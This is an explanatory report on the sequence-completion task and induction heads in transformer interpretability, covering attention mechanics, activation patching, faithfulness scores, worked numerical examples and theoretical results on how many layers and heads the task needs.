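# Sequence completion and induction heads: the standard circuit task in transformer interpretability, and what changes of wording do to it

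## The task, and the parts of a transformer it involves

Sequence completion is the task of continuing a sequence that has already appeared in the same text. In the prompt "David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary John Sam", a list of five names appears once and then repeats without its last name. The correct continuation is "Rachel", because "Rachel" followed "Sam" the first time. The only evidence for this answer is in the prompt, since no fact about people called Sam or Rachel would help predict it.

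Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a longer form of this example, with two complete lists before the broken one. They gave 500 prompts of this simplest kind to three language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, answered every prompt correctly, so a model doesn't need to be large to do this. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also answered every prompt correctly, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 65.8 per cent correctly.

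Researchers care about this simple task because they have been able to work out much of how models do it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) traced the behaviour in very small models to components they named induction heads. Others then used the task to test methods for finding similar mechanisms in larger models. All these models are transformers, the network design behind most current language models.

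### From text to a prediction

A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, often words or parts of words. The vocabulary has about 50,000 entries in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied. Common first names are usually one token each, so the prompt above has nine tokens. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, usually attach a space to the word that follows it. A less common name such as Ralph can be a single token after a space but split into "R" and "alph" without one. The David that opens the prompt may therefore be a different token from the David in sixth place. This doesn't affect the answer here, because it depends on Sam and both Sams follow a space. For simplicity, the two Davids can count as the same token.

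At every position the model computes a score, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

Because the denominator is the same for every candidate, the difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If Rachel's logit is 2 higher than David's, the model gives Rachel about 7.4 times the probability it gives David. Circuit researchers often report this difference because it measures how strongly a model prefers the right answer to a particular wrong one.

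Loss measures how bad a prediction was. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. The loss is about 0.11 nats for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 10.8 for a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens. If a list of tokens is drawn at random from that whole vocabulary and printed twice, no model can average below 10.8 nats on the first copy. On the second copy the loss can fall almost to zero from the second token onward, because each token follows the same token as it did in the first copy.

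That fall is a clear example of in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text in the prompt to predict later text better, without any change to its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures it on ordinary text by subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th, averaged over many examples. A more negative result means the model has gained more from the extra context.

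### What happens between the tokens and the logits

For each position in the prompt a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream at that position. It starts out as a representation of the token there. The model then passes through a series of layers, and each layer has two parts that read the stream and add something to it: a set of attention heads, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer ℓ as

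h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the stream after the attention heads have added their part. (They leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, to keep the formula readable.) After the last layer a final matrix turns the stream into logits. The plus signs matter a good deal. Since every component adds its output to a running sum, a researcher can take out or replace one component's contribution and leave the other terms in place, although later components will then react to the altered stream.

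At the ninth position, the second Sam, the model's prediction of the next token depends on the residual stream, which at first holds little more than the identity of the current token. Rachel is four positions earlier. MLPs process each position separately, so they cannot bring information forward from there. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position to another.

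A head does this with three vectors it computes from the residual stream. The position that receives information supplies a query. That position and every position before it each supply a key and a value. The head multiplies the query with each key to get a score, and turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds it to the stream at the receiving position. If a head at the second Sam puts a weight of 0.9 on Rachel's position, most of what it writes comes from there. If its value and output matrices also turn a representation of "Rachel" into a vector that raises the logit for "Rachel", the head has copied the name.

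Elhage and colleagues stress that where an attention head reads and what it does with the information are separable. Queries and keys determine where the head reads, while the value and output matrices determine what it writes as a result. Sequence completion needs both to work, since a head could read from the right place and write something useless, or copy faithfully from the wrong place.

For the reading half to work, the query that the model computes from "Sam" must match a key at the position of "Rachel", even though the two tokens have nothing in common. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that one layer of attention is not enough, because an earlier head must first write into the position of "Rachel" that "Sam" came just before.

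GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all, and only some of them are involved in any one behaviour. To pick those out, researchers describe the model as a graph. Its nodes are components, such as one head or one MLP, and its edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a part of that graph that accounts for one behaviour. Rai and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and roughly a million in the larger models they use, and they usually report results for circuits that keep 5 per cent of the edges. In GPT-2 small that leaves about 1,600 edges, so such a circuit is much more complicated than the two-head diagram found in introductions.

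### An exact definition, and the pattern underneath

A sequence completion prompt contains at least one complete copy of a base sequence of k tokens, followed by the first j tokens of that sequence, where 1 ≤ j < k. The right answer is token j+1 of the base sequence. In the example, k is 5 and j is 4. Olsson and colleagues use a more compact notation, [A][B] … [A] → [B], which means that if B followed A earlier and A has now occurred again, B should come next. Here A is Sam and B is Rachel. The dots can stand for any amount of other text, so the rule also applies to prose. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it gives "sat".

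The compact rule doesn't determine the answer when A has occurred twice before with two different successors. Rai and colleagues include such prompts, for instance "David Mary Hanna Sam Tom David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary Hanna Sam". Sam is followed once by Tom and once by Rachel, but the answer is Tom because the last Sam comes after Hanna, as it did before Tom. Rai and colleagues still call this sequence completion, which is reasonable because the answer still comes from finding an earlier stretch of the prompt that matches the current one, though the match has to be longer than one name.

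What makes a prompt an instance of the task is its repetition structure, the pattern of which positions hold the same token, whatever those tokens are. One can write it down by giving each new token the next free number. The nine names become

1 2 3 4 5 1 2 3 4,

and the right answer is 5. Nine positions form 36 pairs. In four of them (first and sixth, second and seventh, third and eighth, fourth and ninth) the tokens are equal, and in the other 32 they differ. That list of equalities and inequalities is the whole structure. It doesn't mention names, or people, or English. Two prompts of the same length share a repetition structure exactly when a one-to-one exchange of tokens, applied everywhere, turns one into the other.

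The same nine places can hold very different material:

| Filling | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names | David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary John Sam | Rachel |
| Ordinary words | lamp river under seven green lamp river under seven | green |
| Random tokens, by their number in the vocabulary | 40112 318 9057 22871 1460 40112 318 9057 22871 | 1460 |

The bottom row is the purest form of the task. Elhage and colleagues tested their small models on random tokens repeated three times and thought this was probably the hardest test available, because the usual statistics about which token follows which don't help. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses repeated random tokens partly to keep these statistics from confounding the result.

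By definition, the right answer has the same form for every filling, but a model may not use the same components for every filling, so this has to be tested. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports that models have heads that copy whole words as well as heads that copy single tokens, and that the two kinds operate independently. Copying nonsense tokens depends on the single-token heads, while either kind can copy meaningful text.

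### Tasks that resemble it

Several other behaviours can look like sequence completion from outside, and some prompts allow more than one of them to produce the right answer.

The simplest alternative to sequence completion is recalling a word pair from training. After "Barack", a model tends to predict "Obama". Elhage and colleagues point out that this doesn't require attention. A model with zero layers, which uses only the current token, can store such pairs in the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. If a prompt contains "Barack Obama" and later ends with a second "Barack", both the stored pair and the repetition lead to "Obama", so the output doesn't show which one the model used. The prompt "Barack Rachel John Barack" distinguishes them, because sequence completion requires "Rachel" while the stored pair still favours "Obama".

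Noticing that a token has occurred before is another, weaker operation. When the model reaches the second Sam, a component could register that Sam is a duplicate, and even where the first Sam stood, without providing anything about Rachel. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found two heads in GPT-2 small that attend from a repeated name to its first occurrence, which they named duplicate token heads. They also found two heads that attend to the token just after the first occurrence, which they identified as induction heads. In the list of names, a duplicate token head would read from position 4 and an induction head from position 5, which holds the answer.

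Some papers also use "sequence completion" to mean continuing an ordered series, such as following "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday". Since "Wednesday" doesn't appear in the prompt, the model must already have learned the order of the days. This task and the repetition task can have different answers for the same prompt. After "Monday Friday Tuesday Monday", the next word is "Friday" if the model repeats the earlier pattern and "Tuesday" if it follows the order of the days. In the rest of this report, "sequence completion" refers only to the repetition task.

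The related task with the largest literature is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues tried GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences. It preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of them, with an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. This task also involves repetition, but here the repeated name, John, is the one to rule out. By their summary, it would be enough to collect the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Applying [A][B] … [A] → [B] literally would wrongly predict "the", because the last token is "to" and the earlier "to" was followed by "the".

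Yet the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues describe includes induction heads. At the second John, these heads attend to the word after the first John, as they would in a repeated list, but other heads use their output as a pointer to the first John's position. Different tasks can therefore share components, so finding an active induction head does not establish that the model is completing a sequence.

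### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

Interventions give stronger evidence that a component belongs to a circuit than attention weights do. Attention weights give only a hint, because a head can attend to the right position and contribute nothing to the output.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an uninformative one, to see what changes. The simplest method sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the typical size of what they receive. They instead replaced each head's output with its mean over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. The mean keeps the information that a name belongs in that position, but not which name it is or that one of the names has occurred twice.

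Activation patching is a more targeted intervention. It replaces a component's activation, the numbers it outputs on the prompt under study, with its activation on another prompt. The other prompt is usually a counterfactual prompt, a minimally altered version of the original with a different right answer or none. For the list of names, it could be "David Mary John Sam Peter David Mary John Sam", where the answer is Peter. The researcher runs the model on this prompt and stores a head's output at the last position, then runs the original prompt with the stored output substituted for that head's output. If the logit difference between Rachel and Peter drops from 5 to 2, the head's effect on the original prompt is 3.

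The choice of altered prompt determines what the experiment can detect, because the swap doesn't remove information that both prompts share. The altered prompt should also have the same number of tokens, so that every position has a counterpart. Rai and colleagues follow this rule. In their simplest version, they replace the last two tokens of the pattern, at every repetition, with tokens that do not occur in the original. For IOI, they replace the second "John" with a random name, so the sentence no longer has a single right answer.

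A whole circuit should meet two conditions, which Barez and colleagues call necessity and sufficiency. It is necessary if ablating it impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives ablating everything else. Necessity can be hard to establish. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output in IOI, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads copied the name instead. A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component did nothing in the intact model.

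Faithfulness puts a number on sufficiency. The formula that Rai and colleagues use is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m is a measure of performance, normally the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. G is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit patched from the counterfactual prompt, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. The score is the fraction of the gap in m between ∅ and G that C recovers.

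Take Rachel against Peter again, with invented figures. The full model prefers Rachel by 5, so m(G) = 5. With every component patched, the model behaves as it does on the other prompt and prefers Peter by 5, so m(∅) = −5. A circuit that yields a preference for Rachel of 3 has

f = (3 − (−5)) / (5 − (−5)) = 8/10 = 0.8.

A circuit that favored neither of the two names, with m(C) = 0, would still score 0.5. The score is a fraction of a distance, not the rate of correct answers.

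The score f can fall below 0 or above 1. If the circuit alone favours Rachel by 6, f is 11/10, or 1.1. The circuit then does better than the full model, which can happen when it omits components that lower the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues found two such heads in GPT-2 small, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. They speculate that these heads help the model avoid a high loss when it makes a mistake. If the circuit favours Peter by 7, f is −2/10, or −0.2, which means the circuit has pushed the model further towards the wrong answer than patching everything would.

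Scores above 1 and below 0 both occur in practice. Rai and colleagues report 1.06 for an IOI circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In GPT-2 small, the circuit they found on sequence completion scored 0.60 on that task and −0.47 on IOI. A circuit that scores above 1 isn't a better explanation than one that scores exactly 1, because scoring higher than the full model is also a departure from it.

Published faithfulness figures are also not always on the same scale. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues is known for 87 per cent faithfulness, but they compared the circuit's logit difference directly with the full model's, found a gap of 0.46 out of 3.56, and subtracted no baseline. The score also means little when the model is poor at the task, because m(G) is then close to m(∅), the denominator is small, and minor fluctuations can change the result a lot. This is a good reason to restrict circuit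 studies, as Rai and colleagues do, to tasks that a model performs reasonably well. Even so, they left out one comparison, on a task where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to recall which object was in a box of a given colour. The model was right only 57 per cent of the time, faithfulness ranged from 0.57 to 2.49, and resampling the test prompts could by itself shift the score by about 1.2.

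## How two attention heads complete a repeated sequence

A transformer normally completes "David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary John Sam" using two attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At each position, it attends to the previous token and writes a representation of that token into the residual stream. At Rachel's position, the stream then represents both "Rachel" and the preceding "Sam".

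The later one is the induction head. At the last position it computes its query from the current token, Sam. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at each position represents the token one place earlier:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | David | Mary | John | Sam | Rachel | David | Mary | John | Sam |
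| Key | none | David | Mary | John | Sam | Rachel | David | Mary | John |

Only the key at position 5 matches the query. The induction head attends there, and its value and output matrices read the token at that position and raise the logit for "Rachel". Elhage and colleagues describe the shifted key as the central trick, because it makes a query for "Sam" match the position after "Sam". The same two heads can repeat a list of random tokens if their matrices match and copy all tokens about equally well.

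During the first copy of a list, the current token has no earlier occurrence, but the induction head must still attend to some token. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, it attends to a special token at the start of the text and then has almost no effect. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* reports the same pattern in GPT-2 small. On random tokens repeated twice, head 1 of layer 5 attended mostly to the starting token during the first copy, and mostly to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence during the second.

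### Matching and copying as matrices

Elhage and colleagues describe a head by two products of matrices. Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and W_U the one that turns the residual stream into logits. For a head in the first layer the products are

QK = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E and OV = W_U W_O W_V W_E,

where W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are the head's query, key, value and output matrices. The first product is the QK circuit. It holds a score for every pair of tokens, which determines how strongly one of them, as the current token, attends to the other. The second is the OV circuit, and its entries give the change in one token's logit when the head attends to another. ("Circuit" has a narrower meaning here than a subset of the whole model: it is a path through one head.) With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each product has 2.5 billion entries.

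A head in the second layer reads a stream to which earlier heads have already added something. Suppose the only addition comes from a previous-token head, and write P for that head's product W_O W_V W_E. The stream at position s is then

x(s) = W_E t(s) + P t(s−1),

where t(s) stands for the token at s. The query and the key each contain two parts, so the attention score, which is their product, contains four. Elhage and colleagues write each of them as a product of three factors. The first factor gives the place from which the query's information comes, the second does so for the key, and W compares the two. Id means the position itself and A means one place back. If W matched equal tokens in every case, the four terms would lead from the last Sam to different places:

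| Term | Tokens it compares | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Id ⊗ Id ⊗ W | the current token and the source token | both Sams |
| Id ⊗ A ⊗ W | the current token and the one before the source | Rachel |
| A ⊗ Id ⊗ W | the token before the current one and the source token | both Johns |
| A ⊗ A ⊗ W | the token before the current one and the one before the source | both Sams |

Only Id ⊗ A ⊗ W leads to the answer. From position d to position s, it contributes

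t(d)ᵀ W t(s−1), with W = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P.

W_Q and W_K belong to the induction head and P belongs to the previous-token head, so W combines matrices from both heads. This is called K-composition because the later head computes its keys from the earlier head's output. A later head can also compute its queries (Q-composition) or its values (V-composition) from an earlier head's output. V-composition combines two movements of information into one, and Elhage and colleagues found that it contributed little in their two-layer model.

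W should have larger entries on its diagonal than elsewhere if it matches equal tokens, and so should the OV circuit if it copies them. These matrices have billions of entries, too many to inspect, so Elhage and colleagues summarize them with eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a mixture of tokens that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If an eigenvalue of the OV circuit is positive, attending to the mixture raises that mixture's logits, which is a kind of copying. If an eigenvalue of W is positive, the mixture matches itself. A random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but all the induction heads in their two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both matrices. Copying alone is much more common. By the same measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy.

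Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying, but not proof, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. The matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (3, 7) has two positive eigenvalues, about 0.35 and 5.65, yet the −1 on its diagonal means that the first token lowers its own logit. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

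*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* examines the matrices of a trained transformer small enough to inspect directly, with two layers, one head in each, and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The model's task was to recall which label had followed a given item. One diagonal dominates each layer. In the first layer, it lies one place off centre and links each position to the one before it. In the second layer, it links the current token to the copy of that token written by the first head. A diagonal in the output matrix links the retrieved token to its own logit. This is close to the textbook mechanism, but the task required only that mechanism.

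Elhage and colleagues first reported that their model's induction heads drew on a single first-layer head. After publication, they found a bug in their software. The corrected results showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, which is useful when matching one token isn't enough.

### The example in numbers

Suppose that a match adds 5 to the attention score and every other position scores 0. (All the scores in these examples are invented.) From the last Sam the head can attend to nine positions, its own included, and one of them matches. Softmax, the formula that also turns logits into probabilities, gives Rachel's position a weight of

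e⁵ / (e⁵ + 8) = 148.4 / 156.4 ≈ 0.95.

The other eight positions get about 0.006 each.

In a longer prompt, the same score gives the match less weight, because every position without a match adds 1 to the denominator. Over 1,000 positions, a score of 5 gives the match a weight of only 0.13, and restoring the weight to 0.95 requires a score of nearly 10.

Now suppose that full attention to a token would raise its logit by 10. Rachel's logit rises by 9.5. David, Mary, John and Sam each occupy two positions without a match, so their logits rise by about 0.13. If all logits started at 0, Rachel would clearly be the most likely next token, but its probability would be only 0.21, because the small probabilities of 50,000 other tokens add up. If full attention raised the logit by 15 instead of 10, the probability would be 0.97. A head can therefore put 0.95 of its attention on the right position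 every time while the model gives the right answer quite a low probability.

### When one matching token is not enough

The prompt "David Mary Hanna Sam Tom David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary Hanna Sam" has fourteen positions. Two of them come straight after an earlier Sam, namely Tom's and Rachel's. Both score 5, and each gets

e⁵ / (2e⁵ + 12) = 148.4 / 308.8 ≈ 0.48.

The head copies both names equally, so it can't produce the right answer, Tom, with any confidence.

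Theoretical papers define the task differently for such ties. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) defines the standard task by the most recent earlier occurrence, so the answer after "baebcabebdea" is b, which followed the last earlier a. Under that rule, the answer here would be Rachel. *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) gives all earlier occurrences the same score, as the calculation above does. A trained model may behave somewhere between these two rules. *'Recency bias' in an induction head* describes a two-layer model whose induction head slightly favours the later of two continuations, which is the wrong one in this prompt.

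A second comparison breaks the tie. The token before the current Sam is Hanna. Two places before Tom the prompt also has Hanna, while two places before Rachel it has John. If this second match adds another 5, Tom's position scores 10 and Rachel's still scores 5. Tom's weight becomes

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁵ + 12) = 22,026 / 22,187 ≈ 0.99,

and Rachel's falls to 0.007. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, the extra term is A(−1) ⊗ A(−2) ⊗ W. On the query side a head fetches the token one place back, and on the key side a head fetches the token two places back. They saw two-layer models develop a head that attends further back than the previous token, and presumed that it served this purpose.

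A deeper model can collect information about the two preceding tokens using only previous-token heads. After one head has copied Hanna into Sam's position, a head in the next layer can copy both names into Tom's. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) found this arrangement in an eight-layer model with one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous token, so from layer 3 onward each position had information about the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then did the matching.

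Two comparisons can't separate the candidates if "Hanna Sam" has occurred twice before, once in "Mary Hanna Sam Tom" and once in "Peter Hanna Sam Rachel". Tom and Rachel both score 10, and the attention again splits equally between them. The model needs a third comparison, between the token two places before the current one and the token three places before each candidate. If the prompt ends in "Mary Hanna Sam", this raises Tom's score to 15 and leaves Rachel's at 10. The ratio of their attention weights is then e⁵, or about 148 to 1, as in the two-token case.

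Adding up separate scores works when the prompt contains a complete match, because no other place can score higher. Without a complete match, the head can copy what followed some other name. For example, a place that matches the prompt two and three tokens back, but not on the last token, scores 10 and beats a place that matches only on the last token, which scores 5. A larger score for matching the last token would prevent this.

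Heads in trained models can also be inexact by spreading their attention over several tokens. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* tests a two-layer attention-only model on random tokens in the pattern [A][X][B] … [C][X][D] … [A][X]. Both B and D have followed X earlier, and only the A before the last X shows that B should come next. The model gave B an average probability of 0.065 and D 0.013. Its first layer had a previous-token head and a second head that spread its attention over the last four or five tokens, mostly on the one two places back. Activation patching showed that both heads mattered for this pattern. For somewhat longer patterns the second head mattered most, and when the deciding token was too far back for that head to attend to, the model no longer preferred the right answer.

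A head that averages several tokens may lose their order. In one test, the two tokens before the last were in the reverse of their earlier order, and the model still favoured the earlier continuation by 5.61 logits. The post treats this result as only suggestive. If the interpretation is right, this model matches on which tokens came recently more than on their exact order, which ordinary repeated lists would not reveal.

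### How many heads an exact match needs

Wang, E and colleagues prove that a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs can approximate single-token matching arbitrarily closely at any prompt length. The residual stream must be twice as wide as a token's vector to hold the current and previous tokens side by side. In their construction, the first head uses only positions and the second uses only token content. The first head's score falls by a fixed amount with each step back. If that amount is 5, the immediate predecessor gets a weight of 0.993, and larger amounts bring the weight as close to 1 as needed.

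For longer matches, their construction uses several first-layer heads to fetch the tokens at different distances, and the number of heads must grow roughly in proportion to the length of the match. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a single head in each of two layers is enough for a match of any length k, if the model also has MLPs and layer normalisation. An intermediate version of the proof, with two heads in the first layer, shows the idea. At each position, one head blends the last k tokens, including the current one, and the other blends the k tokens before the current one. Both use weights proportional to powers of three.

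For the Hanna prompt with k = 2, the blend at the last Sam is (Sam + 3 Hanna)/4. The two tokens before Tom give the same blend, and the two before Rachel give (Sam + 3 John)/4. The second layer scores each position by the cosine similarity between the blend of the two tokens before it and the blend at the last Sam, which is 1 for Tom and 0.1 for Rachel. The unequal weights preserve word order, which a plain average would lose. "Sam Hanna" would give (Hanna + 3 Sam)/4, which has a similarity of only 0.6 to the blend at the last Sam.

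Near misses are hard to distinguish from exact matches. A place where Hanna came second to last but some other name came last would have a similarity of 0.9, and separating that from 1 by a score of 5 requires multiplying every similarity by 50. The proof allows that factor to grow without limit. It also uses a residual stream of 6S + 3 numbers for a vocabulary of S tokens, or 300,003 for 50,000 tokens, while the small models of Elhage and colleagues typically have 768. The theorem therefore shows that depth is no obstacle in principle, but it gives little reason to expect that a trained model works this way.

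*Transformers on Markov Data* (2024), by contrast, gives a lower bound for attention-only models, under an assumption about their attention patterns. The last layer cannot match k tokens exactly if the product of (number of heads + 1) over all earlier layers is k − 2 or less. For k = 10, a two-layer model therefore needs at least 8 heads in its first layer, and a model with one head per layer needs at least five layers. The extra 1 presumably stands for the residual stream, which carries information forward without moving it between positions, so that the product counts the routes by which a token can reach a given position.

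The two results are compatible because the two-layer construction relies on MLPs and layer normalisation, which the bound excludes. *Transformers on Markov Data* also reports that trained models with two or three layers handled much longer matches than previous theory suggested.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model no earlier head has written anything, so Id ⊗ Id ⊗ W is the only term left. The key at Rachel's position represents "Rachel" and perhaps the number 5. Its score against "Sam" is whatever the model learned for that pair of tokens in training, and it would be the same if Rachel had followed David. Elhage and colleagues describe such heads as implementing skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if this token occurred earlier and that one is current, make this third one more likely". A one-layer model could learn that names tend to follow names and make all five names in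 the list more likely, but it could not pick out the one that followed Sam.

A single head can complete some repeated sequences on its own. Elhage and colleagues found heads in one-layer models that complete "R" with "alph" when the single token for "Ralph" with a space before it has occurred earlier. That token contains both halves of the word, so no second head has to connect them. A single head can also succeed if every test prompt repeats a list of five names. The answer is then always four places back, so a head that always attends four places back will get every prompt right without matching the current name to its earlier copy. To test for matching, an experimenter should therefore vary the length of the list or the text between the copies.

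Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove the limitation in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. They consider a one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of m numbers, and p bits of precision per number. If it solves the task for all prompts of n tokens, the product hmp must grow at least in proportion to n, even when the alphabet has only three symbols.

The proof uses a puzzle about communication. Alice has a string of k bits and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Alice sends one message, after which Bob must name her i-th bit. As she doesn't know i, her message has to contain at least k bits. Sanford and colleagues write the puzzle as a prompt in which Bob's symbols alternate with Alice's bits. Bob's symbols are all 0 except for a question mark just before the i-th bit, and one more question mark ends the prompt. With Alice's bits 0, 1, 1, 0 and i = 3, the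 prompt is

0 0 0 1 ? 1 0 0 ?

and the right continuation is 1, Alice's third bit.

Suppose a one-layer transformer solves every such prompt. The key and value at each of Alice's positions depend only on her own bit and the position number, so she can compute her share of the attention sum without knowing where Bob's question mark is. For each head, she sends Bob the total weight of her positions and the weighted average of their values, which takes about mp bits. Bob adds the contribution from his own positions and computes the answer. The whole message takes about hmp bits, up to a constant factor, and it must contain at least k bits, where k is roughly half the length of the prompt. This argument fails with two layers, because a previous-token head in the first layer can make the second-layer keys at Alice's positions depend on Bob's symbols just before them.

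Two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed size, and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt length n. The product of these three quantities, hmp, must be exponentially larger for a one-layer model. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states that no single-layer transformer can do the task at every length if its size stays fixed or grows more slowly than the prompt.

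At the lengths that small models handle, though, the theorem excludes very little. The models of Elhage and colleagues typically had 12 heads of 64 numbers each and read up to 2,048 tokens. With 16 bits per number, hmp is 12,288, while Alice's string would have about 1,000 bits, so the bound does not rule out a one-layer solution at that size. The skip-trigram argument, together with experience in training, better explains why trained one-layer models lack induction heads. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues, who had trouble training one-layer transformers on the task and succeeded with two layers. Smeared keys, a change to the architecture that mixes each key with the one before it, remove the need for a second layer.

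### A second route, through positions

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* describes another mechanism, which is possible because GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream at the start. At the last Sam, a duplicate-token head in an earlier layer matches the current token with the first Sam, at position 4. It copies that position's vector, not the token, into the stream at the last Sam. The induction head then forms a query for the next position, 5. Its keys represent positions, so the query matches at position 5, and the head copies the token there, Rachel. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the query.

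Elhage and colleagues point out that a matrix can easily turn "position 4" into "position 5" if position vectors are built from sines and cosines. For example, position p could have the coordinates cos(30°·p) and sin(30°·p). Position 4 then points in the direction 120°, and a rotation by 30° gives 150°, which is position 5. The same rotation moves every position forward by one. With a single pair of coordinates, the directions repeat after twelve positions, so a model needs several pairs that turn at different speeds.

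This route has the same problem with ties. In the Hanna prompt, the duplicate-token head attends to the earlier Sams at positions 4 and 9 and copies a mixture of the two position vectors. After the rotation, the mixture matches positions 5 and 10 equally well, so Tom and Rachel are tied again.

Many models can't use this route in its plain form because their residual stream contains no position vector for a duplicate-token head to copy. The models of Elhage and colleagues supply positions only when a head computes its queries and keys, and the popular rotary method also keeps positions out of the residual stream. *Induction heads*, an illustrated guide to the mechanism, adds that transformers seem able to derive positions on their own and could in theory use those, though it reports no known evidence that any model does.

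The evidence on which mechanism GPT-2 uses is mixed. Olsson and colleagues report signs of the position-based mechanism in it. In their study of indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small's duplicate-token heads copy the position of the earlier occurrence, which is the first half of that mechanism. But they also looked for the previous-token heads that its induction heads rely on through K-composition, and included them in their circuit. *Talking Heads* (2024) studies one such pair, a previous-token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5. So GPT-2 small has the heads needed for the standard mechanism, and it may well use both mechanisms.

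Both routes lead to the same position and copy the same token, so a head's behaviour on repeated random tokens doesn't show which route it uses. *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns against inferring the two-head mechanism from that behaviour in a large model. It notes that even in a two-layer model, where the mechanism is the best short description of what these heads do, they also use many other paths, whose function is unclear.

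## What the original induction-head papers established

Most of what researchers know about induction heads builds on two papers from Anthropic. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues worked out how a very small transformer repeats a sequence. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that the same kind of head might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They described their evidence as preliminary and indirect, and it is much weaker for large models than for small ones.

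### Taking apart a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only transformers, which have no MLPs, and analysed one two-layer model in detail. They multiplied the matrices of each first-layer head by those of each second-layer head to find which heads worked together. A product that is large relative to its factors suggests that the later head reads what the earlier one writes. Most heads had no such connection. The main exception was a first-layer head that attended mostly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two places back. Some second-layer heads computed their keys from its output.

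A software bug made the pattern of composition between heads look cleaner than it was. The faulty formula happened to respond strongly to the kind of composition that induction heads need and to filter out other kinds. The main link was still present after the bug was corrected.

In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the second-layer heads on this link often attended to an earlier instance of the token that came next. Because one well-known paragraph is weak evidence, Elhage and colleagues also drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. The heads still attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. To display this, the researchers multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, because otherwise an inactive head that attends to the starting token by default would look active.

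The result, a diagram of attention, is good evidence that the heads attend to the right place when ordinary statistics about words can't guide them, but it doesn't measure how often the whole model completes the sequence correctly.

The positive eigenvalues described earlier were a further check. Elhage and colleagues considered whether it was circular, since they had chosen these heads for their strong K-composition and then examined the matrix that K-composition produces. They answered that strong composition gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues. A matrix could be just as large but match each token with an unrelated one.

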